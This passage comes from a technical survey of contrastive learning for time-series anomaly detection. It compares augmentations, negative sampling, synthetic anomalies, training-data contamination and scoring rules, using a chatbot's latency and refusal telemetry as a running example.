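They do assume that the surrounding minutes largely determine how to embed a minute. Each view masks each minute with probability one half, so in three out of four pairs at least one view lacks that minute's reading. Training therefore favours embeddings that the encoder can infer from the neighbouring minutes, and these may miss one-minute spikes. Yue and colleagues use this to detect anomalies. They embed the newest reading once with a mask and once without, and treat a large difference between the two embeddings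 as a sign that the reading doesn't fit its context.

The TS2Vec paper also compares other choices of positives on 128 classification datasets. The original method's average accuracy was 82.9 percent. It fell to 80.7 percent with nearby time steps as positives and to 78.0 percent with stretches from anywhere in the same series. Adding noise to the original method lowered accuracy to 81.4 percent, as did adding random scaling, and shuffling segments lowered it to 79.6 percent. These results are for classification, and a method that classifies well may still be poor at detecting anomalies.

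### Altered copies of the window

Many methods make positives by altering the anchor, which is called augmentation. They assume that the alteration doesn't change the meaning of the window. The table lists common augmentations and, for each, an anomaly from the chatbot that it could hide. The descriptions are close to those in *Towards Enhancing Time Series Contrastive Learning* (2023) and *Automated Contrastive Learning Strategy Search for Time Series* (2024).

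| Augmentation | What it does to a window | Anomaly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jittering | Adds random noise to every reading | A request rate stuck at exactly 140 |
| Scaling | Multiplies the readings by one random factor | Latency twice as high all hour |
| Shifting | Adds one random constant to the readings | A refusal rate two points higher all hour |
| Permutation | Cuts the window into segments and shuffles them | Latency that climbs all hour |
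| Time masking | Blanks random time steps | A one-minute spike in latency |
| Frequency masking | Removes some of the window's frequencies | A script that sends requests every five minutes |
| Channel masking | Blanks random channels | A counter that has stopped working |

Scaling needs particular care. *Self-supervised Contrastive Representation Learning for Semi-supervised Time-Series Classification* (2022) recommends a scaling ratio of 2 as sufficient for any time series. With raw latency, that ratio turns 3 seconds into 6, which is the fault the operator wants to catch. The recommendation makes more sense for classification, where the category often doesn't depend on magnitude.

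The same paper proposes normalising the series first. On the common scale used earlier, a latency of 3 seconds is 0, and doubling it still gives 0, so scaling changes the size of the fluctuations around the mean, while shifting changes the level. The size of the shift also matters. The forecasting method *CoST* (2022) draws its shifts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread of 0.5. If that means half a standard deviation, a typical shift in the chatbot's latency is 0.3 seconds. This could hide a small rise, but a jump from 3 to 6 seconds, ten times the typical shift, would probably remain visible.

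Normalising each window separately can also remove the level, even without augmentation. Subtracting a window's mean makes an hour at 6 seconds look the same as an hour at 3 seconds. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* compared three ways of normalising windows with no normalisation, using two classical outlier detectors. No normalisation had the best average rank in most experiments.

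Channel masking is attractive because telemetry often has gaps, and most of them don't warrant an alert. Sun and colleagues assume that a measurement with randomly masked channels still carries similar information. But if the training code masks the refusal rate by setting it to zero, the encoder learns to ignore a broken refusal counter that reports zero. Yue and colleagues mask hidden vectors instead of raw readings because any raw value used as a mask could also be a real reading. This keeps masked values distinct from real zeros during training, but an encoder that learns to do without a whole channel may still miss that channel's failure. A fixed rule is more dependable here. The chatbot should refuse about 24 questions an hour even at night, so an hour with no refusals should trigger an alert.

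Published experiments don't settle which augmentations are best. *REBAR* (2023) notes that jittering and scaling hurt TS2Vec, yet two other well-known methods, TF-C and TS-TCC, rely on them. *Resampling Augmentation for Time Series Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues analyzed eight augmentations and found that the best choice depends on a series' seasonality, trend and noise.

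The choice of augmentation also affects detection. *TS-OOD* (2025) tested how well encoders recognise kinds of series absent from training, using AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar series gets a higher score than a familiar one. On one dataset, AUROC was 0.76 when the augmentation changed magnitude and 0.61 when it was jittering. Discarding magnitude can evidently work better when the differences of interest are not in magnitude.

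### CALAD and the choice of channels

*CALAD* (Hong and Hur, 2026) alters only the channels it estimates to be irrelevant to anomalies. It has no labels, so it bases this estimate on reconstruction error. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the windows, then LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, predicts the average error from the channels' readings. Channels with a non-zero coefficient count as relevant. In one example from MSL, a benchmark of spacecraft telemetry, only 9 of 55 channels did.

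CALAD makes a positive by perturbing the frequencies of the irrelevant channels and leaving the relevant ones alone, and makes a negative by doing the reverse. Once an encoder has learned from these examples, each window's nearest neighbour in the embedding space becomes its positive for a second round of training. This assumes that windows with similar embeddings show the same behaviour. Neighbours can come from anywhere in the data, so they offer more variety than altered copies, but training on them also carries over the first encoder's failures to tell different behaviours apart. If that encoder ignores the refusal rate, for example, a window's nearest neighbour may have a very different one.

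CALAD did best on three of four benchmarks. On MSL, its F1 score was 68.2, compared with 52.3 for the next best method. TS2Vec reached only 29.9 on that benchmark, barely above the 29.4 for random scores, which supports the caution about classification results.

The experiment on the channel idea is much narrower, covering a single MSL series. F1 was 78.5 when CALAD altered channels selectively and 66.5 when it altered all of them. Precision was above 99 percent both times, so the gain came from recall, which rose from 50 to 65 percent. However, the selective version perturbed frequencies while the other used random noise, so the type of alteration could explain some or all of the gain.

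CALAD has an extra output that reconstructs the original window, which forces the embedding to retain details that contrastive training for invariance could discard. When Hong and Hur removed this output in another experiment, F1 on the whole of MSL fell from 68.2 to 58.3.

For the chatbot, the estimate of relevance could go wrong in two ways. When anomalies are rare, reconstruction error mostly reflects how hard normal readings are to rebuild, so the fluctuating request rate might count as relevant while the steady refusal rate gets a coefficient of zero. CALAD would then train the encoder to ignore refusals. LASSO also tends to keep only one of two strongly correlated channels. If it kept answer length and dropped latency, the positives would break the correlation between them, and the long answers that arrived too fast would become harder to detect. Hong and Hur aim only to separate the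 channels roughly, so an engineer should review the list before training.

### Two records of the same event

A customer's question produces a trace and several log lines, and a designer can treat them as a positive pair. This assumes that everything important appears in both. The encoder learns to keep what the records share, so it may discard information about a blocked reply that only the log mentions. But the pairing also makes disagreement between the records easier to detect. If a faulty cache returns a stored answer, the log shows an answer but the trace has no span for the language model, so the two embeddings should be unusually far apart.

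Rahman (2026), in *CSTS*, sets conditions on pairs like this for security telemetry. CSTS, the Canonical Security Telemetry Substrate, converts records from different vendors into a common graph of users, computers, processes and other entities, with typed relationships such as "authenticates to" between them. A training example is a part of this graph over a limited period, and a view is an altered version of it. A view may hide non-critical attributes, sample some of the neighbouring entities, move to an adjacent period, leave out one source, or keep one kind of data, such as the graph alone. It has to meet five conditions:

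- Identity: the central user, computer or other entity stays the same.
- Relationships: every relationship still connects entities of the right types.
- Time: the view covers a coherent period.
- Provenance: the source, processing history and confidence of the data remain traceable.
- Meaning: the view may show less, or show it at a different resolution, but the interpretation of the behaviour must not change.

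The identity condition would stop a designer from pairing two customers' sessions merely because they look alike. Software could check the first four conditions fairly easily. The fifth takes judgement, and it determines what the detector misses. For example, an operator who worries about a wave of blocked replies can't accept a view that leaves out the filter's log, even if showing less sounds harmless.

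### Choosing and checking augmentations

*Time Series Contrastive Learning with Information-Aware Augmentations* (2023) asks for high fidelity and high variety: altered copies should keep their meaning and still differ enough to teach the encoder something. These aims conflict, and operators seldom have labelled anomalies with which to find the right balance. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, automate the search with unlabelled validation data, but they tested their method on images. For a service with a handful of channels, an engineer can do the work by hand:

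1. List the benign variations in each channel, with their sizes. Traffic at a given hour may vary by 20 percent from one weekday to the next, and a minute of readings sometimes goes missing.
2. List the anomalies that somebody would act on, again with sizes, such as latency above 5 seconds for half an hour, a refusal rate of 5 percent, or a dead counter.
3. Pick augmentations that imitate the first list, and check whether any of them can turn a normal window into something on the second. Scaling the request rate by 0.8 to 1.2 is fine. Scaling it by 15, to cover the difference between night and noon, would hide noon traffic at night.
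4. After training, insert each anomaly into normal windows that the encoder has not seen, and measure the distance to the nearest training embedding before and after. If doubling the latency barely changes the distance, the encoder ignores it. *Robust and Explainable Detector of Time Series Anomaly via Augmenting Multiclass Pseudo-Anomalies* (2025) describes eleven types of inserted anomaly that could serve as further tests.
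5. If an anomaly stays hidden, weaken the augmentation responsible, confine it to other channels, or put a fixed limit on the channel concerned.

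## Negative pairs: the variation a detector should notice

The encoder has to retain whatever distinguishes a negative from the anchor in order to push the two apart. If every negative contains a stalled request counter, the encoder will learn to recognise stalled counters and perhaps little else. Other windows from the same telemetry are easy to use as negatives, but nearly all of them are normal. Designers can also alter windows to look anomalous, which helps only if the alterations resemble real faults. Alternatively, they can train the encoder without negatives.

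### Other windows as negatives

Many methods use the other windows in the training batch as negatives. Suppose we add another normal window, with similarity 0.8, to the batch in the earlier InfoNCE example, which has a temperature of 0.1. Its exponential is 2,981, compared with 7.4 and 2.7 for the other negatives, and it raises the loss from about 0.001 to 0.31.

Differentiating the loss shows how hard training pushes each negative away:

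$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau) + \sum_i \exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

The normal window at 0.8 receives 99.7 percent of the repulsion, so this step mainly separates a false negative pair, two windows that should lie together. At a temperature of 1, the same window would receive only 49 percent.

But a higher temperature also weakens the repulsion from hard negatives, the negatives that lie close to the anchor, and some of these really do show different behaviour. If the window at 0.8 had a refusal rate three points above normal, the encoder would learn a subtle and useful difference from the concentrated repulsion at a lower temperature. The loss cannot distinguish this case from the false negative pair.

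Choosing negatives from distant times doesn't solve the problem, because telemetry repeats. Zamanzadeh Darban, Webb and colleagues (2023) argue in *CARLA* that a temporally distant window can be a good positive. The chatbot's telemetry at noon on Tuesday, for example, looks much like its telemetry at noon on Wednesday. In a batch of 256 windows drawn at random from ordinary weekdays, each anchor has about 11 negatives that start within half an hour of its time of day.

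This also happens within an hour. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis In Microservice Using Neural Granger Causal Discovery*, point out that TS2Vec treats time steps at the same phase of a cycle as negatives. Suppose a script sends the chatbot a burst of requests every five minutes. In a 60-minute overlap, 11 other minutes share the anchor's phase, and they supply 22 of the anchor's 118 negatives from the same series.

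An engineer who knows the cycles can exclude such windows from the denominator. This is easy for daily and weekly patterns but harder for sales, holidays and undocumented scripts.

### Spreading normal windows out or packing them together

False negative pairs are one result of a wider conflict between one-class training, which draws all normal windows towards a centre, and contrastive training with batch negatives, which pushes normal windows apart. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) call this class collision in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* and consider it a serious flaw for anomaly detection.

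InfoNCE usually compares embeddings scaled to length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) shows that as the number of negatives goes to infinity, the repulsive part of the loss is lowest when the embeddings are spread evenly over that surface. An even spread helps tell many categories apart, but it is bad for anomaly scores because every anomaly then has a normal window nearby.

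For example, suppose 360 normal training windows are spaced evenly around a circle. Any new window on the circle, however strange, is then within half a degree of one of them. If the training windows instead occupy only a quarter of the circle, a strange window placed at random on it has a three-in-four chance of falling outside their arc.

Sohn and colleagues propose several remedies. The first is a moderate batch size, since having fewer negatives puts less pressure on the representations to spread out. This contradicts the usual contrastive learning advice to make batches as large as possible.

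Their second remedy adds transformed copies of the training examples and treats each copy as a separate example. A photograph of a dog and the same photograph rotated 90 degrees become negatives for each other. The rotated copies take up part of the sphere, which can leave the upright photographs in a more compact region. For the chatbot, the copies might be windows reversed in time.

They also separate training from scoring. After contrastive training, they discard the last layers, where the loss is applied directly, and fit a simple one-class detector to the embeddings from the layer below.

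In the tests, images from one category counted as normal and all others as anomalous. Averaged over five image collections, plain contrastive training reached an AUROC of 0.868, and adding transformed copies raised it to 0.898. An encoder trained only to predict how far an image had been rotated scored 0.882, which was also better than plain contrastive training. Telemetry has no natural equivalent of an upright photograph, so finding the right transformations would require testing.

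### Training without negatives

Lin and colleagues avoid false negative pairs by using positives only. Their positives are two overlapping stretches of the same series, and their loss comes from SimSiam, a method developed for images. With $X_1$ and $X_2$ as the two stretches, $f$ as the encoder and $g$ as a small extra network, it is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos\big(g(f(X_1)),\, \text{sg}(f(X_2))\big) + \cos\big(g(f(X_2)),\, \text{sg}(f(X_1))\big)\right]$$

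The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the embedding in brackets as a fixed target and adjusts the weights only through the other side.

An encoder that gives every window the same embedding would minimize this loss, as it would Deep SVDD's. SimSiam avoids that solution because of how training proceeds. Initially, random weights give different windows different embeddings, which serve as targets. Each update fits the extra network's output to the current targets, and the next update computes new targets from the updated encoder. In practice, this alternation usually preserves the differences between windows, although the loss does not guarantee it.

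The extra network and the stop-gradient are both needed to prevent collapse. Without the extra network, the two halves of the loss would together give the encoder a gradient in the same direction as training with no stop-gradient, but half as large, and the embeddings would collapse. BYOL, a slightly older method, also has the extra network but takes its targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's.

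Collapse is easy to check for. If the embeddings have 32 coordinates and length 1, each coordinate should have a standard deviation of around $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18, across different windows. A value near zero means the encoder has stopped distinguishing the windows.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *MultiRC* that without negatives all features end up looking similar, and they add hard negatives made by corrupting normal windows with controlled noise. Their claim is too strong as a general rule, because stop-gradient training can avoid complete collapse. A milder version is plausible, because a positives-only loss doesn't reward the encoder for retaining the refusal rate, and an encoder can discard that channel while keeping its embeddings well spread. Lin and colleagues used their encoder to trace the causes of faults after an alarm, so their results don't show whether it would detect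 the faults.

### CARLA and injected anomalies

CARLA takes its negatives from the anchor itself. It copies the window and damages it, which produces a synthetic anomaly. The positive is a window from shortly before. The loss compares squared distances between embeddings of the anchor $a$, the positive $p$ and the negative $n$:

$$L = \max\left(\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\right)$$

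Training on an example stops once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin $\alpha$. CARLA never trains two normal windows from different days to be far apart, so it avoids false negative pairs unless the damage used to create a negative is too slight to matter.

The algorithm injects five types of anomaly into randomly chosen channels:

| Type | What CARLA does | For the chatbot |
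|---|---|---|
| Global | Moves one reading 3 to 5 standard deviations from the window's mean | One minute with a latency of 5 to 6 seconds |
| Contextual | Does the same relative to a short stretch around the reading | A smaller spike during a quiet quarter of an hour |
| Seasonal | Speeds up or slows down a stretch by a factor of 2 or 3 | A script that doubles its request frequency |
| Trend | Raises a stretch by 3 to 5 standard deviations | Half an hour with latency 2 to 3 seconds higher |
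| Shapelet | Holds a stretch at one value | A request rate stuck at 140 |

The anomalies that CARLA injects cover several of the chatbot's problems, including the flat line that fixed limits miss. They are less representative of the long answers that arrived too fast, because each of those readings was only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, a much smaller deviation than the injected spikes and shifts.

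A second stage turns the embeddings into a decision. The encoder learns to sort windows into ten classes, so that each window shares a class with its five nearest neighbours and not with its five furthest. The largest class counts as normal, and the anomaly score is one minus the probability of belonging to it. This could cause false alarms for a service with several normal modes. If the chatbot's night traffic formed its own class, the detector would flag every night as anomalous.

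Zamanzadeh Darban and colleagues compared CARLA with ten other detectors. The table gives F1 scores in percent on the five multichannel benchmarks, without point adjustment, a lenient scoring rule.

| Detector and its negatives | MSL (spacecraft) | SMAP (spacecraft) | SMD (servers) | SWaT (water plant) | WADI (water network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA: synthetic anomalies | 52.3 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 72.1 | 29.5 |
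| TS2Vec: other time steps and series | 29.9 | 37.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 | 12.0 |
| DCdetector: none | 22.7 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 21.7 | 24.7 |
| Random scores | 29.4 | 30.3 | 17.3 | 21.7 | 12.4 |
| Best of seven others | 47.3 | 51.9 | 45.9 | 76.3 | 22.8 |

TS2Vec and DCdetector did about as well as random scores on most of these benchmarks. That fits the argument against taking negatives from the batch and against using none, but the methods also differ in their networks and scoring rules, so the negatives may not explain the whole gap. The best of the other detectors, which mostly reconstruct or forecast the data, came much closer to CARLA and beat it on SWaT. CARLA's precision on MSL was 39 percent, so about three in five of the time steps it flagged were normal.

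### Slight alterations and the router study

CARLA's anomalies are fairly obvious. A detector that must raise very few false alarms needs a boundary close to normal behaviour, and negatives that differ only slightly from normal windows may help it learn one.

Carter, Mancoridis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Router Security using BERT*, built negative pairs from a home router's activity. They recorded its network packets and its system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and turned both into sequences of tokens. Each anchor is a stretch of normal activity, and its positive is the next stretch. The negative is a later normal stretch with 10 or 20 percent of its tokens replaced by random ones. Training uses only normal activity, and an isolation forest then scores the embeddings.

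The comparison is clearest on network packets, where the version without mutation uses the same later stretches unaltered. The table shows the percentage of malware windows detected at a target false alarm rate of 0.5 percent.

| Malware | No mutation | 10 percent | 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads code from the internet | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tries to log in to other machines | 50 | 100 | 21 |
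| Combines several attacks | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Slowly sends data to an attacker | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Some of these striking results rest on very little data. The download produced 180 packets, enough for only one complete window of 100, so its jump from 0 to 100 percent may concern a single window. The combined attack produced about 12 windows and the slow theft of data about 240, which makes the result for the slow theft the most convincing of the four. Carter and colleagues treat the extreme values as case studies because they tested one router with scripted malware and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds.

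On system calls, 10 percent mutation improved detection for two of the eight kinds of malware and left the other six unchanged. For the combined attack, detection rose from 14 to 57 percent of 199 windows. This comparison isolates the effect of mutation less well because the version without mutation also chose its negatives differently. It sampled 50 candidates and took the one farthest from the anchor. Carter and colleagues call this hard-negative mining, but the farthest candidate is the easiest negative. Their loss becomes zero once the negative's similarity to the anchor is 0.1 below the positive's, so distant negatives often contribute nothing to training.

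Carter and colleagues attribute the gain to harder negatives, but it seems at least as likely that swapping tokens gives the encoder a real difference to detect. An unaltered later stretch may show the same behaviour as the anchor, leaving the encoder no legitimate way to separate them. Swapping a tenth of the tokens introduces events that don't belong in their surroundings. Neither explanation accounts for the much worse result at 20 percent, and the best rate for another system would have to be found by experiment.

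In a live test, the system-level detector read all of the router's activity together, and each kind of malware ran ten times. At the strictest setting, normal activity raised alarms 0.11 percent of the time. The detector caught five kinds of malware in all ten runs, the combined attack in six, and the download in three, but it never caught the slow theft of data. At a false alarm rate of 1.67 percent, it caught everything, typically in well under a second.

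*TPA-AD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls the size of the alteration more directly. The paper studies train bearings, where early wear is hard to distinguish from normal vibration. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal windows, and the upper end of its errors on those windows becomes a target range. A second network then edits each channel step by step until its reconstruction error falls in that range. The edited windows serve as negatives, and the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest normal embeddings.

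This places negatives close to the boundary without anyone specifying a fault, but it won't generate anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs accurately. The two-channel autoencoder described earlier had zero error when answer length and latency rose together by six standard deviations, so a method that searches for higher error would never produce that anomaly.

### When synthetic anomalies don't resemble real ones

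A synthetic anomaly is based on a guess about what will go wrong. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that the settings used to generate such anomalies determine whether self-supervised detection works.

*CAPMix* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the mismatch between injected and real anomalies "anomaly shift" and distinguishes two ways it happens. Synthetic anomalies too close to normal teach the detector to flag ordinary fluctuations. If they are too extreme, it learns to react to exaggerated faults and misses subtle ones.

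CAPMix builds on an earlier method, CutAddPaste, which cuts a stretch out of one window, optionally adds a rising or falling trend to some channels, and pastes it into another window. Pasting twenty minutes of noon traffic into a night window creates a realistic contextual anomaly in a chatbot's telemetry. But pasting Tuesday noon traffic into a Wednesday noon window may produce a normal result, which CutAddPaste still labels anomalous. Both methods use these labels to train a classifier instead of pushing embeddings apart, but a bad synthetic anomaly misleads either kind of training.

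CAPMix first revises the labels. It averages the training windows into a typical one and measures each synthetic anomaly's distance from it with dynamic time warping, which tolerates small differences in timing. Write $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ for the mean and standard deviation of the real training windows' distances. The label of a synthetic anomaly at distance $d$ is then

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d > \mu_d + \gamma\sigma_d \\ 1/\gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

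With $\gamma = 2$, CAPMix labels a window near the average one as half anomalous. This average suits a steady service better than the chatbot, whose average window would lie between night and noon traffic. A request rate stuck at 140 may be close to that average, so CAPMix could weaken the label of a real fault.

CAPMix tones down extreme anomalies with mixup, which blends windows and their labels in the same proportion. Blending 30 percent of a 40-second latency spike with 70 percent of a normal 3-second reading gives 14.1 seconds and a label of 0.3. CAPMix blends both the raw readings and the network's intermediate outputs.

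Mou and colleagues tested each part on eight public benchmarks. The scores are F1 in percent at the best possible threshold.

| Training | AIOps (internet services) | SMD (servers) | ASD (applications) | ESA (satellite) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic anomalies | 74.3 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.3 | 29.1 |
| CutAddPaste | 77.4 | 22.2 | 38.2 | 18.6 | 46.3 |
| With revised labels | 80.1 | 24.1 | 42.3 | 18.6 | 47.3 |
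| With mixup | 78.2 | 23.8 | 45.6 | 84.5 | 57.5 |
| CAPMix (both) | 80.5 | 27.4 | 61.3 | 84.5 | 60.7 |

The satellite column is the best evidence that the form of the synthetic anomalies matters. CutAddPaste's anomalies barely helped on that benchmark, but blending them with normal data raised F1 from 18.6 to 84.5. This increase accounts for more than half of CAPMix's average gain over CutAddPaste. The paper's main comparison gives CutAddPaste a lower average, 40.0, because it lists the Exathlon score as 23.8, while the test of individual parts lists it as 73.7. The 23.8 is identical to the Exathlon result without synthetic anomalies, so it may be a copying error.

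Other detectors outperform CAPMix on some datasets. On SMD, AOC, which uses no synthetic anomalies, scored 60.9, more than twice CAPMix's score. On ASD, RedLamp, which uses synthetic anomalies like CAPMix, scored 69.6.

The number of synthetic anomalies matters too. *AnomalyGen* (2026) generates artificial system logs and adds them to the training data of existing detectors. Unsupervised detectors performed best with small additions, at ratios of 0.01 to 0.1. They performed worse at a ratio of 1 because about half of the synthetic data was anomalous, compared with about 15 percent of the test data. Detectors trained on labelled logs were much less sensitive to the amount added.

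### Anomalies hidden in the training data

Unlabelled telemetry also contains real anomalies. When an incident goes unnoticed, its neighbouring windows become positive pairs in training, so the encoder groups them in a tight cluster of their own. The detector then stores that cluster among its examples of normal behaviour. If it scores new windows by distance to the nearest training embedding, a repeat of the incident gets an anomaly score close to zero.

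Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Matters*, describe the problem in production at Alibaba Cloud. They use processor use and job delays to detect overloaded machines running Flink, a system for processing streams of data. Their training data come from live clusters and contain many overloads. BeatGAN, a detector based on reconstruction, reached an F1 of only 10.7 on this data. After the researchers removed some of the anomalies from the training set by hand, its F1 rose to 25.0. Recall rose from 6 to 20 percent, while precision fell from 39 to 32 percent. DCdetector's F1 rose only from 17.1 to 20.1.

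Manual cleaning doesn't scale to thousands of machines, so Zhuang and colleagues changed the loss. Their encoder normally learns to give all time steps in a window similar embeddings. To stop it from doing this to anomalies, they compute an "anomaly boundary" $A$ for each time step, which is the number of standard deviations between its reading and the window's mean, summed over the channels. If $D$ is the distance between embeddings that training would otherwise minimise, the loss is in simplified form

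$$L = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } A \leq D \\ A - D & \text{if } A > D \end{cases}$$

The loss decreases $D$ when it is above the boundary and increases it when it is below. Suppose latency is 3 seconds in 59 minutes of an hour and 40 seconds in the remaining minute. The boundary is about 7.7 for the 40-second minute and 0.13 for each of the others, so training leaves that minute's embedding far from the rest.

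On the Flink data, the full method's F1 was 65.3, compared with 51.4 without the boundary. On SWaT, whose training data are clean, the boundary added only about two points. An isolation forest scored 53.1 on the Flink data, well ahead of every deep detector in the comparison except the full method, including the partly cleaned BeatGAN. It is a baseline worth running first on contaminated telemetry.

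The boundary protects only against readings that are unusual within their own window. If latency stays at 6 seconds for the whole hour, no minute deviates from the mean, and the encoder can still learn the incident as normal. The boundary would also do little to stop the encoder from learning long answers that arrive too fast as normal.

CAPMix's synthetic anomalies offer a different defence against contamination, since they give the detector explicit examples of abnormal behaviour even when the supposedly normal data also contain anomalies. Mou and colleagues added increasing numbers of anomalies to the AIOps training set, 3.9 percent of which was already anomalous. CutAddPaste's F1 gradually declined, while CAPMix's stayed higher than CutAddPaste's at every level. However, Mou and colleagues also write that training sets with expert labels keep those labels. If the added anomalies were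 labelled, they gave the detector extra training examples of abnormal behaviour instead of contaminating the normal data.

The researchers also released a dataset from the AI clusters of Kuaishou, a Chinese video company that uses CAPMix in production. It records processor, memory, disk and network use, along with signals such as the number of waiting tasks, once a minute on seven machines over 16 days. They call this setting highly contaminated, by which they mean here that harmless events look like faults. For example, a scheduled log rotation causes a sharp burst of disk activity. They created the faults by running workloads that overloaded processors, leaked memory or flooded the disks.

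CAPMix reached a precision of 80 percent and an F1 of 79 on this data. In the plotted examples, log rotation triggered a strong response from a one-class support vector machine but little from CAPMix. The faults were introduced deliberately and made up more than a third of the test readings, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary operation.

An operator can remove some contamination without any new method. Incident tickets, deployment records and outage reports show when something was known to be wrong, and the operator can leave those periods out of the training data, though faults that nobody noticed will remain.

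## From embedding to alert: scores, thresholds and false alarms

To turn an encoder's embeddings into alerts, the operator has to choose a scoring rule and a threshold. A poor choice of either can make the alerts unreliable even if the encoder is good.

### Distance to the nearest normal embeddings

The simplest rule stores the embeddings of normal training windows and measures how far a new embedding $z$ is from the $k$-th closest of them, $z_{(k)}$:

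$$s(X) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Nearest-neighbor distance makes no assumption about the shape of the normal region. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested it on images, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of normal ones. It wrongly accepted 29 percent of unfamiliar images, compared with 38 percent for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. With a contrastively trained encoder, these rates were 11 and 17 percent, respectively.

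If an anomaly has contaminated the store, the rule misses repeats of it. A larger $k$ helps only if the store holds fewer than $k$ copies of the anomaly. If hour-long windows slide forward a minute at a time, a ten-minute fault appears in 69 of them, so a $k$ of 10 gives little protection.

Storing every embedding also takes space. *PaAno+* (2026) groups them using k-means clustering and keeps only the embedding closest to each group's centre. Keeping a tenth of the embeddings barely reduced accuracy. Deciding what to keep is harder when some normal behaviour is rare, since a rare embedding might also be an unnoticed anomaly. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, removed image patches that had no support from other images. This cut contamination to nearly zero and improved detection in all 12 comparisons. But accuracy rose further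 as they kept more patches, even though contamination increased. The strictest filter probably removed useful normal examples too.

### Mahalanobis distance and the trouble with one centre

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the store with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the coordinates vary together:

$$s(X) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a point lies from the mean, allowing for correlation between channels. Applied directly to the chatbot's answer length and latency, it gives 6.7 for the long answers that arrived too fast and 6.2 when both channels rise by six standard deviations, the case that the small autoencoder reconstructed perfectly.

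The formula needs enough data to invert $\Sigma$. A week of separate hourly windows provides only 168 embeddings, and TS2Vec's embeddings have 320 coordinates, so $\Sigma$ would have no inverse. The formula also assumes that normal data form a single, roughly Gaussian cloud. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that image embeddings often violate this assumption because their lengths vary too much. For example, plain black images can produce short embeddings that are scored as normal. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

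Scaling doesn't help when a service has two separate kinds of normal behaviour. Suppose the shop also runs a batch job for an hour every night to rewrite product descriptions with the language model. In a two-dimensional embedding space, ordinary windows lie around (0, 0) and batch windows around (10, 0), with a spread of 1 in each direction. One morning the job gets stuck and keeps running alongside customer traffic, which produces a window at (5, 0).

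| Score | Middle of ordinary traffic | Middle of batch job | Stuck job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the overall mean | 0.4 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean | 0.2 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Distance to the nearer of two centres | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With a single centre, the fault scores lower than the healthy batch job. Any threshold that catches the stuck job also raises a false alarm every night, and adding the covariance matrix doesn't change the order. The remedy is to compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each cluster and use the nearest:

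$$s(X) = \min_c \lVert z - \mu_c \rVert$$

An engineer who knows the schedule can define the clusters by hand, or k-means can find them. The original problem returns if there are too few clusters, while an unnoticed incident may get its own centre if there are too many.

Unequal spreads cause a subtler failure. If the batch job is so regular that its windows have a spread of only 0.2, a batch window 2 units from its centre is ten standard deviations out. But a distance of 2 is normal in ordinary traffic, so a single threshold loose enough for ordinary traffic would miss it. A covariance matrix shared between clusters doesn't help much, since ordinary traffic dominates it. *COMET* (2026) scales distances to the local density of normal embeddings, so that small deviations count in dense regions. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies machine sounds, warns that such scaling goes wrong when the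 neighbourhood used to estimate density extends beyond the cluster. With seven stored batch windows and a neighbourhood of ten, three of the neighbours would be ordinary traffic.

### Reconstruction error

Detectors with a decoder $g$ can use the error $s(X) = \lVert X - g(f(X)) \rVert^2$ instead. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that the failure in the two-channel example is general for linear autoencoders. Such a network reproduces every point on a flat surface through the normal data, and the surface has no edge, so points arbitrarily far from any normal window can have zero error. In their experiments, non-linear autoencoders behaved similarly and could also reconstruct points in the gap between two normal clusters, where the stuck batch job could fall.

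In the two-channel example, embedding distance and reconstruction error each miss an anomaly that the other catches. Long answers that arrive too fast have an embedding at the centre but a large reconstruction error. When both channels rise by six standard deviations, the error is zero but the embedding is far from the centre. Using both scores, each with its own threshold, would catch both anomalies. Bouman and Heskes caution that embedding distances don't always work in practice either.

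### Thresholds from held-out data

The usual threshold is a quantile. The operator holds back $n$ normal windows from training, scores them with the finished detector, and sorts the scores from $S_{(1)}$ to $S_{(n)}$. For a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is

$$\delta = S_{(m)}, \quad m = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

With 999 windows and a target of 1 percent, $\delta$ is the 990th lowest score, and nine scores lie above it.

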